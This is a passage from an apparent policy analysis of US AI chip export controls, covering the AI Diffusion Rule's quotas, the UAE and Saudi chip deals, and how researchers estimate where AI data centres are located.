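For an operator with universal certification, 100,000 chips could make up no more than 7 per cent of its worldwide computing power, so it would need the equivalent of about 1.43 million H100s or more in total (100,000 / 0.07). An American operator of exactly that size would have to keep the equivalent of at least 714,000 H100s in the United States. Only the largest cloud companies could have used this route.

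The rule was less clear about American companies without certification. One paragraph of the licensing policy set a presumption of approval for any company headquartered in the favoured group, while another applied the quota to any shipment into a middle-group country. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, every licence for an uncertified company counted against the host country's quota.

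At its theoretical peak, a cluster of this size would reach 10^26 operations in about 12 days. The limit on training would therefore have restricted its owner in practice. The owner could have used the chips to serve customers or train smaller models, but would have needed special permission for a frontier run. An American company that built the same cluster in Norway would have needed neither a licence nor that permission.

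### What the rule would have done to location

In the earlier three-country example of investment diversion, a licensing burden made a site slightly more expensive. A quota instead adds almost nothing to a site's cost up to the limit and blocks any chips beyond it. Small data centres would have stayed where they were, while large ones would have needed certification or a site in another country.

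Suppose a site costs 1.00 a year in a favoured country and 0.90 in a middle-group country that needed no licences before 2025. A company that could not get certification for a large site would have moved it to the favoured country and spent 0.10 more a year, an example of investment diversion. The extra cost is probably modest for most projects, since production costs differ only slightly between countries in Lokshin's model. A long wait for electricity in the favoured country could cost more than that.

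The Gulf started from a different position, because its buyers already needed a licence for every advanced chip. CSIS expected the United Arab Emirates to gain from the rule, which offered a clearer path to approval. If licensing had kept a data centre out of a cheaper Gulf site, certification could have brought it there and saved resources, even though the same rule could have caused investment diversion in Southeast Asia.

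The limits might have made American operators move fewer sites than one would expect from the percentages. According to data from the research firm SemiAnalysis that CSIS cites, the United States already had over half of the world's AI data-centre capacity, and the favoured group as a whole had more than three quarters. An operator whose capacity was distributed in those proportions would have complied without moving anything. Oracle, however, planned to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia, which CSIS thought would probably take it over the 7 per cent limit.

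Malaysia had the most to lose from the quotas. SemiAnalysis projected that its data-centre capacity would grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3,500 in 2027. ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent company, was expected to lease 628 megawatts of that. Some of this growth was a response to earlier controls, which kept Chinese companies from freely buying the same chips for use in China. If those data centres would have been built in China under equal access to chips, moving them out of Malaysia would not count as diversion from the cheapest site.

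The rule would also have changed who owned data centres in the middle group. An American operator with the equivalent of two million H100s could have put 140,000 of them in one country, while all uncertified companies there would have shared a quota of 50,000. Local customers would therefore have had a strong reason to rent from American cloud companies. This would count as supplier diversion only if local operators would have supplied the same computing more cheaply.

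### Arguments over the rule

The Biden administration's main argument was that the United States should not offshore a technology with military uses. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) describes the concern that, without limits, the industry would move to countries that offer generous subsidies, flexible regulations and low wages but do not share US interests. A cap on large clusters would have kept frontier training in the favoured group of countries even if other places were cheaper.

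Defenders also valued the rule as leverage. Governments could double their quotas by aligning their export controls with those of the United States, and companies could get far more chips by accepting tighter security. The leverage was probably stronger over companies, because security certification raised their limits to several times the original level, while governments had no defined way to move from the middle group to the favoured one. The Carnegie Endowment wanted any replacement to explicitly offer countries that possibility.

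The Bureau of Industry and Security said a staged release would also give people time to understand each generation of models and develop safeguards before the largest clusters spread. But the certification requirements mostly concerned theft, illicit re-export and misuse of the chips. Operators did not have to test models for dangerous capabilities, so any safety benefit would have come from the delay.

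Another argument for a worldwide rule was that narrower controls only move smuggling elsewhere. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the United States restricted exports to the Gulf and Central Asia in 2023, partly over illicit re-export to China, and smuggling then appeared in Southeast Asia. Controls there might push it to India or Latin America. But the rule's exception for small orders left a loophole, because someone could set up many shell companies and obtain up to 1,699 chips a year through each. The Carnegie Endowment suggested cutting the limit to about 300, then doubling it every year for three years.

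The critics' strongest economic argument was that the rule would push countries toward other suppliers. Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* (2025) predicted that limits on about 150 countries would reduce demand for US-designed chips and encourage those countries to build computing industries without American technology. Nvidia, which had the most sales to lose, also publicly opposed the rule, Kharon reported.

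CSIS thought that Huawei, China's leading AI chip company, was at least one or two generations behind Nvidia and could not replace it in the short run. It was more worried that middle-group countries would slowly develop a cheaper alternative together, good enough to reduce their dependence on Washington. CSIS also thought that alienating partners may be acceptable to keep control if extremely powerful AI is two or three years away. But if the competition lasts for decades, a rule that gives partners a reason to leave could defeat its own purpose.

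Critics also said that the quotas would shrink. CSIS calculated that the total processing performance (TPP) of 50,000 H100s equals that of about 22,000 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips, or 13,000 of the GB300s that followed. These chip counts somewhat overstate the loss, because the total computing power stays the same. The main problem for a middle-group country was that its quota stayed fixed while frontier AI required more computing power. A country of India's size would have been affected first, and the Carnegie Endowment expected India to reach its limit quickly.

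Both think tanks thought the exclusions would harm diplomatic relations. CSIS objected to the defence that few middle-group countries had a chance of building frontier AI anyway, because forbidding a government to try is different from telling it that it is unlikely to succeed. Carnegie Endowment wanted to add Israel, Switzerland and the remaining EU countries, including Poland and Portugal, to the favoured group. It also wanted to drop the 7 per cent limit, which it thought did little for security. It still preferred corrected tiers to separate negotiations with every government, which it expected to overwhelm officials.

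### Non-enforcement in May 2025

On 13 May 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security announced that it would formally repeal and replace the AI Diffusion Rule (*Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule*). It blamed the rule for burdening companies, holding back innovation and damaging relations with dozens of countries by putting them in a second tier. Jeffery Kessler, who headed the agency, told enforcement staff not to apply the rule.

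The same day, the agency issued guidance about Huawei's AI chips, illicit re-export and the use of US chips to train Chinese models. The controls on China and the licence requirements for the Gulf and Central Asia remained. Baker McKenzie noted in *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs* that the announcement had not changed the text of the export regulations. The rule was therefore still on the books, although the government had promised not to enforce it.

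### What happened before the deadline

Companies could use the rule's licence exceptions and certifications as soon as it was published. *New BIS License Types C76*, a notice to exporters, introduced filing codes for shipments to certified operators. The Bureau of Industry and Security also put up a public dashboard to track national quotas. These steps are evidence of preparation, but they do not show whether the quotas would have moved any data centres.

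India and Israel complained about the rule, according to the Carnegie Endowment, and an Oracle executive published a series of posts against it. These reactions show that governments and companies expected to lose something, but not that any country switched to another supplier because of the quotas.

The rule gave buyers a reason to order early. Companies did not have to follow the new licence requirement until 15 May, and chips already in transit on that date could still arrive under the old terms until 16 June. The quota counted chips licensed since the start of 2025. Exports to Malaysia needed no licence before the deadline, so chips delivered there in the spring would apparently have used none of its quota.

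A rise in shipments during those months would not by itself show that buyers were stockpiling, because demand for AI chips was growing anyway. A better test would compare orders from middle-group countries with orders from the favoured group, whose buyers had no quota to avoid. Even a clear difference would reflect only buyers' response to the announcement, and some of the extra orders would have replaced later ones.

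### The withdrawn draft of early 2026

The promised replacement did not appear in 2025. In late February 2026, the Commerce Department sent other agencies a draft titled "AI Action Plan Implementation". According to Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026), it would have required US permission for virtually all exports of AI chips. Alper and Nellis, reporting for Reuters, described requirements that grew with the size of the installation:

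- Below 1,000 chips, a buyer might still need a licence. To qualify for an exemption, the exporter would have to monitor the chips and the buyer would have to accept software that prevents them from being linked into a cluster.
- Up to 100,000 chips, the buyer's government would have to give assurances to the United States.
- Up to 200,000 chips, US export control officials might also visit the site.
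- From 200,000 chips, officials were considering a requirement for foreign investment in US data centres or for security guarantees.

The draft would have treated allies much like everyone else. Under the 2025 rule, a 100,000-chip cluster needed certification in Malaysia but no licence in Germany, whereas the draft would have required assurances from both governments. Equal requirements would have removed one cause of investment diversion between foreign countries, but the investment condition would have pulled money towards the United States. That condition would also have been easier for rich governments to meet than for poor ones. The draft did not cover model weights.

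Saif Khan, a former national security official in the Biden administration, told Reuters that the draft could help prevent illicit re-export and make the largest clusters more secure. But he considered the licence requirements too broad, and worried that the Trump administration meant to use them as leverage over allies. The Commerce Department said that it did not want to return to the Biden approach and was discussing how to formalise the model it used in its agreements with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

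The department withdrew the draft on 13 March without giving a reason, as Freifeld (2026) reported. A former official told Reuters that the withdrawal probably reflected disagreement within the administration over how to combine AI dominance with national security. The withdrawal left the 2025 rule, still unenforced, without its promised replacement.

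## Bilateral chip deals with the Gulf states

The United States granted chip access country by country while its general rule stalled. On 14 July 2026, Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that the administration no longer planned to replace the AI Diffusion Rule, according to *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) by the law firm Morgan Lewis. Four days earlier, his agency had eased controls on the United Arab Emirates to carry out a deal between the two governments.

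### From a framework to a shipment

A bilateral deal sets out what each government will do, but companies can ship chips only after the Commerce Department issues licences to particular companies or writes an exemption into the export regulations. The exemption for the Emirates took 14 months.

In May 2025, the US and UAE presidents attended the unveiling of a planned 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi (U.S. Department of Commerce, *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1*, 2025). G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company, leads the project with American partners. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is also the UAE's national security adviser. The campus is to start with Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt data centre that OpenAI and Oracle will operate. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *OpenAI Stargate UAE* that the data centre will hold the equivalent of about two million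 Nvidia H100 chips.

The framework kept the existing licence requirement for the Emirates. Fortune (2025) reported that officials were considering letting the country buy more than a million leading Nvidia chips. The partnership permits up to 500,000 a year, according to The Next Web's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*, but in November 2025 the US government cleared G42 for only 35,000 GB300s.

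Even the smaller number, G42's approval, was generous by the standards of the AI Diffusion Rule. CSIS calculates that the rule's quota for all uncertified buyers in a middle-group country was equivalent to about 13,000 GB300s over three years. G42 was approved for nearly three times that many, and the partnership's yearly ceiling is about 38 times as large as the quota.

### Who can receive chips without a licence

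In July 2026, the Emirates moved from country groups D:3 and D:4 to A:5. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) still requires a licence for advanced chips bound for the Emirates unless the final recipient and every end user are on a new list. Without that condition, nearly any buyer there could have received the chips without a licence, because the Bureau of Industry and Security enforces the licence requirement only in the D groups and against companies with a D:5 parent.

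| Recipient in the Emirates | Advanced chips | Other sensitive goods under a licence exception | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the Ministry of Defence and the armed forces | No licence | Yes | None stated |
| G42 and Core42 | No licence | No | 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | No licence | Yes | None stated |
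| Everyone else, including state-owned companies and government contractors | Licence | No | |

The licence exception in the third column, Strategic Trade Authorization, covers goods such as some military items, commercial satellites and the thermal cameras used to guard data centres. Core42 is G42's digital infrastructure company.

A supplier needs no licence for 10,000 chips that Oracle installs in Abu Dhabi, but needs one for 100 of the same chips ordered by a state-owned Emirati bank. Because the location is the same, the exemption in effect favours certain companies. Smaller American cloud companies are not on the exempt list either, and have to apply before they can compete on equal terms with Amazon or Google.

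Applicants write to the Bureau of Industry and Security, and the Commerce Secretary decides within 30 days, after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. The Bureau intends to "favorably review" licence applications involving MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, but Morgan Lewis points out that this statement is in the introduction to the rule and does not authorise any shipment.

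A listed company still has to obey the rules on end uses and end users. According to the law firm Covington, a licence remains necessary if the chips go to a company with a Chinese parent, or if the exporter knows that they will train models for a Chinese company for military-intelligence purposes. Covington also says that the licence requirement for the most powerful chips in the Emirates rests on the worldwide requirement that the AI Diffusion Rule added to the regulations. The government had kept that text without enforcing it against most countries, and relied on it for the Emirates.

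### The April 2027 deadline

The approvals for G42 and Core42 expire automatically on 6 April 2027 unless the Bureau gives notice otherwise. If the two have not become US companies by then, they have to apply again.

Morgan Lewis notes that the rule does not define what it means to "become U.S. companies". Morrison Foerster's *U.S.-UAE Cooperation Deepens, as BIS Eases Export Control Restrictions on UAE* takes it to mean having a US headquarters. G42 could also register a new company in the United States or sell a majority of its shares to Americans, and it could do any one of these without the others. If G42 opened an office in Texas but kept its Emirati owners, it would satisfy a headquarters test, but control of the chips would change little.

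In July, the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan relayed a Wall Street Journal report that G42 was considering selling some shares to American investors (*«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين*, 2026). In September, Bloomberg reported exploratory talks about a majority stake. According to The Next Web, the options include an American majority shareholder or a new entity in the United States, and G42 has made no final decision. A company representative declined to comment on the talks.

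G42 already has American shareholders, including Microsoft and the private equity firm Silver Lake, so a minority stake has evidently not been enough. The exemption for American companies has no expiry date, but the government can amend it, so The Next Web goes too far in arguing that American ownership is the only arrangement that would not need renewing.

The deadline weakens G42's position in any sale. Buyers know that the company loses its exemption in April unless it restructures or wins a new approval, so they can offer a lower price. Some of the exemption's value would then go to the new American shareholders.

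The Stargate UAE campus depends less on whether G42 keeps its approval. Epoch AI thinks G42 will probably own the chips there and that OpenAI will use them. But OpenAI and Oracle are both on the list with no expiry date, so either could import chips in its own name if G42 lost its approval. The exemption covers shipments, so chips G42 had already installed would presumably stay in place.

### What the Emirates gave in return

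In March 2025, the Emirates pledged to spend $1.4 trillion on American technology, energy and infrastructure, which Fortune reported had helped their case for more chips. They also promised to match investments at home with investments in American AI infrastructure, and reaffirmed this in July 2026, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026). OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* likewise describes Emirati funding for Stargate sites in the United States alongside the Abu Dhabi cluster. It is hard to tell how much of this investment is new, because US officials already value Emirati direct investment in the country at more than $1 trillion, and Emirati funds would have kept investing there without a chip deal.

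G42 said in December 2023 that it would phase out purchases from Huawei, which had supplied it with servers and other data-centre equipment (Fortune, 2023). In April 2024, after G42 had removed its Huawei equipment, Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company and took a board seat and the right to audit how G42 used Microsoft's technology.

Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic growth, energy and environment, told Congress in February 2026 that G42 had agreed to build a monitoring system for its own data centres. The system is meant to let American officials confirm that nobody uses G42's clusters in the Emirates in breach of US export rules. Helberg called it "unprecedented" and said that other partner countries might adopt it.

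The Bureau of Industry and Security cited Emirati support for Operation Epic Fury, the American and Israeli strikes on Iran that began in February 2026, as a reason for the upgrade. The Next Web cites a Wall Street Journal report that Sheikh Tahnoon approached the White House directly after the war began.

G42 gave up Huawei equipment well before the 2025 framework, so the chip deal cannot have been the immediate reason, but the company was already trying to keep its access to American technology. The military support came just before the change of country group. A country's status therefore depends on more than how well it guards its chips, and a partner that had the same safeguards but had stayed out of the war could have received less.

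### Saudi Arabia and the American AI Exports Program

Humain, the AI company of Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund, planned to have 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre capacity by 2030 and 6 gigawatts by 2034, according to Semafor's *Abu Dhabi’s G42 eyes chip options beyond Nvidia*. Its chief executive told Semafor that customers had already taken all the capacity in its existing data centres and those under construction. By September 2026, Humain was planning more than 6 gigawatts and seeking an initial $2.5 billion from investors, according to the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026).

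Saudi Arabia made offers similar to those of the Emirates. It pledged $600 billion of investment in the United States in May 2025, and the Commerce Department cleared Humain that November for the same number of chips as G42, subject to security and reporting conditions. But the kingdom has kept warmer ties with Chinese companies, according to Semafor, while the Emirates committed to American chips.

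Saudi Arabia has not received the same status. It is outside A:5, as Freifeld (2026) noted in *US makes it easier to export certain military items*, and Humain is not on a list like the Emirati one. Israel, which carried out the strikes on Iran with the United States, is also outside the group. Military support alone therefore does not explain the upgrade, and the Saudi case suggests that a large investment pledge does not either. There are too few countries to compare to determine which concession mattered most.

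President Trump created the American AI Exports Program by executive order in July 2025 to promote exports of the "full stack", meaning chips, data-centre equipment, models and applications that American companies sell as a package. According to Morgan Lewis, the packages must comply with export controls and end-user policies, so existing licence requirements for chips still apply. Partners contribute mainly by buying American products at every level, which leaves little room for Chinese suppliers. A buyer that wanted only the chips might pay more for the rest of the package than it would elsewhere, which would be a form of supplier diversion.

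Morgan Lewis expects the Emirati rule to become the template for other Gulf states. If so, each new partner would have its own list of approved companies, and officials would have to decide on applications one at a time.

### What is running, licensed and announced

No part of the Abu Dhabi campus was operating in early December 2026. Khazna, G42's data-centre company, has finished the two buildings that will provide the first 200 megawatts, and they are now being commissioned (tested before normal use), according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. The National (2025) had reported a target of the third quarter of 2026, so the first phase is at least two months late.

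| Project | Capacity | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE, first two buildings | 200 MW | Built, not yet operating |
| Khazna data centre in Ajman, outside the campus | 100 MW | Close to delivery |
| Rest of Stargate UAE | 800 MW | Preparations for the next phase under way |
| Rest of the Abu Dhabi campus | 4,000 MW | Announced, plan under revision |
| Humain in Saudi Arabia | More than 6,000 MW | Mostly planned, some data centres operating |

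*UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reported the coming delivery in Ajman. Epoch AI estimates that Stargate UAE is more than a year behind schedule and expects it to reach its full gigawatt around January 2028, at a capital cost of $37.9 billion. However, Epoch AI's latest satellite image, from November 2025, showed no clear sign of work on further buildings.

From November 2025, G42 could buy 35,000 GB300s, which would not be enough to fill the first phase. By CSIS's conversion, they have the computing power of about 135,000 H100s, while Epoch AI expects the first 200 megawatts to hold the equivalent of 253,000. The July exemption removed the purchase limit for the companies on the list.

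The other four gigawatts are much less certain. In October 2025, G42 was in advanced talks with Google, Microsoft and the chip company AMD, among others, according to Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (2025). Then the war with Iran made the Emirates reconsider where to build critical infrastructure. *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, cites six people who described a quiet revision of the plan. The country intends to replace the single ten-square-mile site with a network of smaller, hardened ones, according to Stan's *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (2026).

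### Investment creation or diversion

Whether the campus saves resources depends on where its computing would have been done without the deal. American customers are likely to use most of it, so it probably would not have been done at another Emirati project.

| Likely site without the deal | Effect of moving to Abu Dhabi |
|---|---|
| A more expensive site in a country that needs no licence, such as the United States | Investment creation |
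| A cheaper site in a country that needs no licence | Investment diversion, if Emirati money or politics caused the move |
| A cheaper site in another Gulf state, where licences remain | Investment diversion |
| No site, because power or capital was lacking | More computing, if the chips would otherwise have sat idle |

In July 2026, a company could generally ship advanced chips to Norway or Malaysia without a licence. The exemption lets the listed companies ship to Abu Dhabi on the same terms, which puts it level with those countries and ahead of Saudi Arabia. If Saudi sites are cheaper, companies that choose Abu Dhabi to avoid licensing are examples of investment diversion.

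OpenAI's most likely alternative was a site in the United States, where it is building other Stargate data centres. It is unclear whether Abu Dhabi is cheaper, but the difference is probably small, judging by Lokshin's model. On a capital cost of $37.9 billion, a 5 per cent difference would be about $1.9 billion in either direction. The change after the war from one large campus to several hardened sites could cancel out a saving of that size, because the separate sites presumably cost more.

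Cost may not have decided the location. A company may accept a somewhat more expensive site in return for capital and government customers. OpenAI has signed agreements with Abu Dhabi's government, energy companies and sovereign investors, and funds from the region are reportedly in talks to join a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*).

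Supporters of the campus could also argue that it adds computing power, because the Gulf has money, land and energy. According to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*, the campus will run on nuclear, solar and gas power. Because chip production is limited, the campus adds to the world's computing power only if its chips would otherwise have sat unused for lack of electricity. Khazna took about 18 months to go from clearing the land to completing the first two buildings, which is an advantage only if comparable sites elsewhere would have taken longer to get power.

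The Bureau of Industry and Security expects about 50 fewer licence applications a year under the rule, which would save 25 hours of work and $950. This estimate covers only the paperwork, for chips and other goods together. Delay was probably the larger burden, since G42 waited six months after the framework for its first 35,000 GB300s. Ending such delays saves resources even if Abu Dhabi is slightly more expensive than the alternative.

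The promise of matching investment moves money in the other direction, towards the United States. If an Emirati fund puts a data centre there that it could have built more cheaply elsewhere, that is investment diversion. Core42 became the main tenant of a data centre in Minneapolis in May 2026, taking 20 megawatts, according to Bloomberg's *UAE’s AI Leader Anchors New Downtown Minneapolis Data Center* (2026). But Core42 also wants American customers, so it might have taken the space without any promise. The project is also far smaller than the campus.

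On this evidence, the deal could create investment or divert it, and either effect would probably be small compared with the cost of the chips. The deal matters more for who owns the computing power and which government can control it.

### Does a deal bind the partner to US rules?

David Sacks, who advised President Trump on AI, made the main case for the deal with the Emirates in May 2025. He wrote that American companies still had the best technology but China was catching up fast, and that the country that built its "partner ecosystem" fastest would win. On this view, refusing the Emirates would have sent them back to Chinese suppliers, while a deal gives Washington influence over how they use the chips.

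The UAE's record gives this argument some support. G42 gave up Huawei equipment, accepted audits by Microsoft and agreed to let American officials monitor its data centres. It also needs new chips every year, so the US government can punish a violation by stopping shipments. Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, defended the July rule on security grounds and called some commentary on it inaccurate, as Combs (2026) reported in *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*. These commitments cover the chips and who uses them, not whether models trained there must be tested for dangerous capabilities.

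Critics worry most that the Gulf could become a route for American chips to reach China. Freifeld notes that the Emirates are the only member of group A:5 outside the multilateral export control regimes, so the United States has to rely more on its own agreement with them. American officials also have less control over the chips once they arrive. They could order an operator in Texas to shut down a cluster, but in Abu Dhabi they would need help from the Emirati government or an American company that runs the site. Most of the public evidence that the monitoring system works comes from Helberg, an official who defended the sales.

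American ownership partly answers this objection. The US government has more legal power over a company with American owners, which may be why it wants G42 to become one. But the US government would still have no police or courts in Abu Dhabi, and a company there must also obey Emirati law.

Democrats in Congress also questioned the motives for the deal. A company linked to Sheikh Tahnoon bought 49 per cent of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency business of the Trump family, shortly before Trump returned to office and months before the chip approvals. Helberg denied that the purchase had won the Emirates access they would not otherwise have had, and no authority has found improper conduct. But if a partner could get access through private payments, its security commitments would be weaker evidence that it deserved the chips.

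The war added a risk that export rules cannot remove. Iran has threatened the Stargate site in Abu Dhabi, and an attack there could destroy computing power that OpenAI relies on. Spreading the campus over several hardened sites would make it harder to destroy but would give American officials more places to inspect.

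## Where large AI data centres are being built

About three quarters of the world's AI computing power is in the United States, and roughly a tenth is in China. The Gulf campuses hardly affect these figures yet because most are still only planned. Researchers can estimate fairly well where the chips are, but estimating where they would be if every country had equal access is much harder.

### Three ways to count

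Most public estimates come from Epoch AI, whose researchers have used three methods. The oldest is a list of GPU clusters (groups of linked AI chips) compiled from public sources. The United States had about 75 per cent of the listed clusters' total performance in March 2025 and China about 15 per cent, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). Epoch AI reported similar shares for May. Germany, Japan and France, which have long had large scientific supercomputers, had very small shares.

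The list depends on what companies disclose, and Chinese operators disclose little. US Federal Reserve staff (2026) used the data and treated the Chinese figures as a lower bound. The list also mixes planned clusters with running ones. For example, it includes a later phase of the Abu Dhabi campus at the equivalent of 20 million H100s, a very rough guess based on the announced power and a 2030 completion date. Adding up the list without removing planned clusters therefore overstates the Emirates' existing computing power.

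The second method uses trade data. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes a tool, released in October 2026, that combines customs records with data on domestic production. By this count, 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself. The method can detect purchases that no company announced, but smuggling distorts its results. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total AI compute. If the customs count attributed all of those chips to the countries that declared them, China's true share would be closer to 15 per cent.

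The third method is to study individual sites. Analysts find a data centre through news reports, permits or satellite images, then count the cooling units outside it and the fans on each unit. From these counts they estimate how much heat the site can remove, and therefore how much power its computers can draw. The owner's known chip purchases suggest which chips are inside. Epoch AI expects its power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value four times out of five.

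In early December 2026, Epoch AI's dataset covered 99 sites with 15.7 gigawatts of IT power, the power their computing equipment can draw. Epoch AI estimated that these sites held 46 per cent of the world's AI computing power, with a range of 30 to 79 per cent. The dataset covers mostly American sites and misses many below 100 megawatts. Only three of the 86 sites in an earlier version were Chinese, according to Globaia's *The Build-out*, a visualisation of the data. The dataset is therefore a good guide to the largest sites but not to national shares.

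| Measure | United States | China | Other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance of known GPU clusters, May 2025 | About 75% | 15% | About 10% |
| AI chips since 2022, from customs and production data | 72% | About 10% | About 18% |

The two methods use different evidence, so their agreement on the American share is reassuring, though the same organisation produced both. The 2025 shares are also going out of date quickly. In the data that Globaia (2026) republished, computing power at the 86 sites grew sixfold between January 2025 and September 2026.

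Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which has its own list of sites of 10 megawatts or more, projects that Europe will have around 2 gigawatts of AI data centre capacity by the end of 2026, about 5 per cent of the world total. It projects almost 21 gigawatts by 2031, with France overtaking the Nordic countries, assuming companies and governments build most of what they have announced.

Counting buildings makes the United States look less dominant, because a small office server hall counts the same as a gigawatt campus. By that measure, the country has 5,427 data centres, or 45 per cent of the total, according to an Allianz Trade study described in Insurance Business' *US AI imports surge, report finds*.

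Electricity is a better measure than buildings, but it is still misleading because national statistics usually don't separate AI from other computing, and a megawatt supports very different amounts of AI work depending on the chips. The American cloud company CoreWeave has a 42-megawatt building in Norway with the equivalent of about 50,800 H100s, by the estimates in Globaia's copy. Alibaba's site in Zhangbei, China, has 169 megawatts but the equivalent of only about 31,900 H100s, because it uses the weaker H20. The Norwegian building has more than six times the computing power per megawatt, so energy figures overstate China's position.

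### Location, ownership and use

A data centre's location does not show who owns or uses its chips. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. The share located in the United States is almost the same, but a Microsoft server in Malaysia counts only towards the companies' share.

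Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, found similar gaps across the wider AI supply chain. Companies headquartered in Switzerland have nine of the positions they recorded, while activity on Swiss territory accounts for one. Companies headquartered in Vietnam have one, while activity on Vietnamese territory accounts for four. They stress that neither kind of connection is enough to give a government control.

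An official counting data centres by country could reasonably assign DayOne's large site in Johor to Malaysia, Singapore, China or the United States. DayOne began in Singapore as the international arm of GDS, a Chinese data-centre company that still owns 25 per cent of it, according to Asia Times. It leases much of its new Malaysian capacity to ByteDance, according to CSIS. The most advanced chips in such data centres are usually American designs.

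Researchers know least about how these data centres are used. Most frontier developers do not own the chips they train on, according to Epoch AI, and their contracts with cloud companies are often secret. Epoch AI also thinks most AI compute probably does not go to frontier developers. A country can therefore have a lot of data centre capacity without hosting any frontier training.

Counts of AI models also do not show where data centres are being built. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* assigns each model to the country of its main developer, so it would count a model that OpenAI trained in Norway as American.

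### What decides a site

Differences in electricity prices are small compared with the cost of servers. Epoch AI estimates the capital cost at about $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, of which $26 billion is for servers and networking and $12 billion for land, buildings and utility works. Cooling and other equipment add 20 to 50 per cent to the power a site needs, and average consumption is 60 to 80 per cent of capacity. At the middle of both ranges, a one-gigawatt site uses about 8 terawatt-hours a year, so each extra cent per kilowatt-hour costs it about $80 million a year. If the servers and networking last five years, they cost $5.2 billion a year. Electricity that is three cents per kilowatt-hour cheaper would save about $240 million a year, less than 5 per cent of that.

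Delay costs much more than higher electricity prices. If finished servers wait six months for power, the owner loses about $2.6 billion of their useful life, as much as the three-cent difference in electricity prices would cost over ten years. A company that can postpone delivery of the chips loses less.

Few countries can supply power for 30 gigawatts of data centres. Epoch AI (2025) estimates that this is equal to roughly 5 per cent of average US electricity demand and 2.5 per cent of China's. The share would be far larger in a smaller country. Construction times for the largest sites range from just over a year to about 3.6 years, according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026).

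Companies can save time by expanding a site that already has a grid connection. Meta's Prometheus campus in Ohio began as an ordinary data centre in 2017. Meta converted it for AI in early 2025 and planned to raise its power from 319 megawatts to more than 1,360 by late 2026. American cloud companies built most of their earlier campuses in the United States, so expanding existing sites keeps new capacity there whatever the chip rules are.

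Local opposition, however, makes it harder to build in the United States. The planning commission of Wilmington, Ohio, put off a decision on an Amazon data centre because of "unanswered questions", GlobeSt reported. CNBC counted 41 local ballot measures on data centres in ten states on 3 November 2026, and voters sided against the industry in nearly all of them, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Opponents complained about utility bills, water use and air pollution, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026). These votes bind only the places that held them, so developers will probably try another county first, but foreign sites become more attractive if enough places refuse.

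Other local governments compete for the same projects. The development authority of Fulton County, Georgia, approved a $700 million investment in AI hardware by Elon Musk's X Corp in 2024, and Texas sites have received tax breaks. According to CSIS, operators "naturally gravitate" to places with cheap power, few obstacles and financial incentives. Outside capital has also become more important. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that the capital spending of the five big cloud companies would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. That gives countries with large investment funds, such as the Gulf states, more bargaining power.

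Data laws affect serving users more than training models. If a law requires banks to keep customer records in the country, their AI provider needs servers there. Training is less affected because a developer can usually copy its data to another country once and bring back the finished model. Gary Wojtaszek, a director of GDS, told Asia Times that a Chinese company cannot import the chips but can send its data abroad, train there and import the result.

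Network distance also matters mainly for serving, and political decisions can change it. After the US government raised security concerns about data reaching mainland China, the builders of several undersea cables avoided Hong Kong and connected Taiwan, the Philippines or Singapore. Doug Adams, who runs NTT Global Data Centers, told Asia Times that most customers in the region would rather be in or near Singapore than in Hong Kong. US chip rules also treat Hong Kong as part of China, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not officially offer their chatbots to consumers there. The cable routes, chip rules and chatbot restrictions all push customers away from Hong Kong at about the same time, so it is impossible to tell from Hong Kong's experience how much the chip rules contributed.

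| Influence on the site | Can researchers separate it from chip licences? |
|---|---|
| Power price and grid delays | Yes, by comparing sites in countries with equal chip access |
| Permits and local opposition | Yes, because licensing does not differ between US counties |
| Data laws | Mostly, if they can tell training from serving |
| Network distance | Partly, because security policy has moved cables as well as chips |
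| Capital and subsidies | Not in the Gulf, where governments negotiated investment and chips together |
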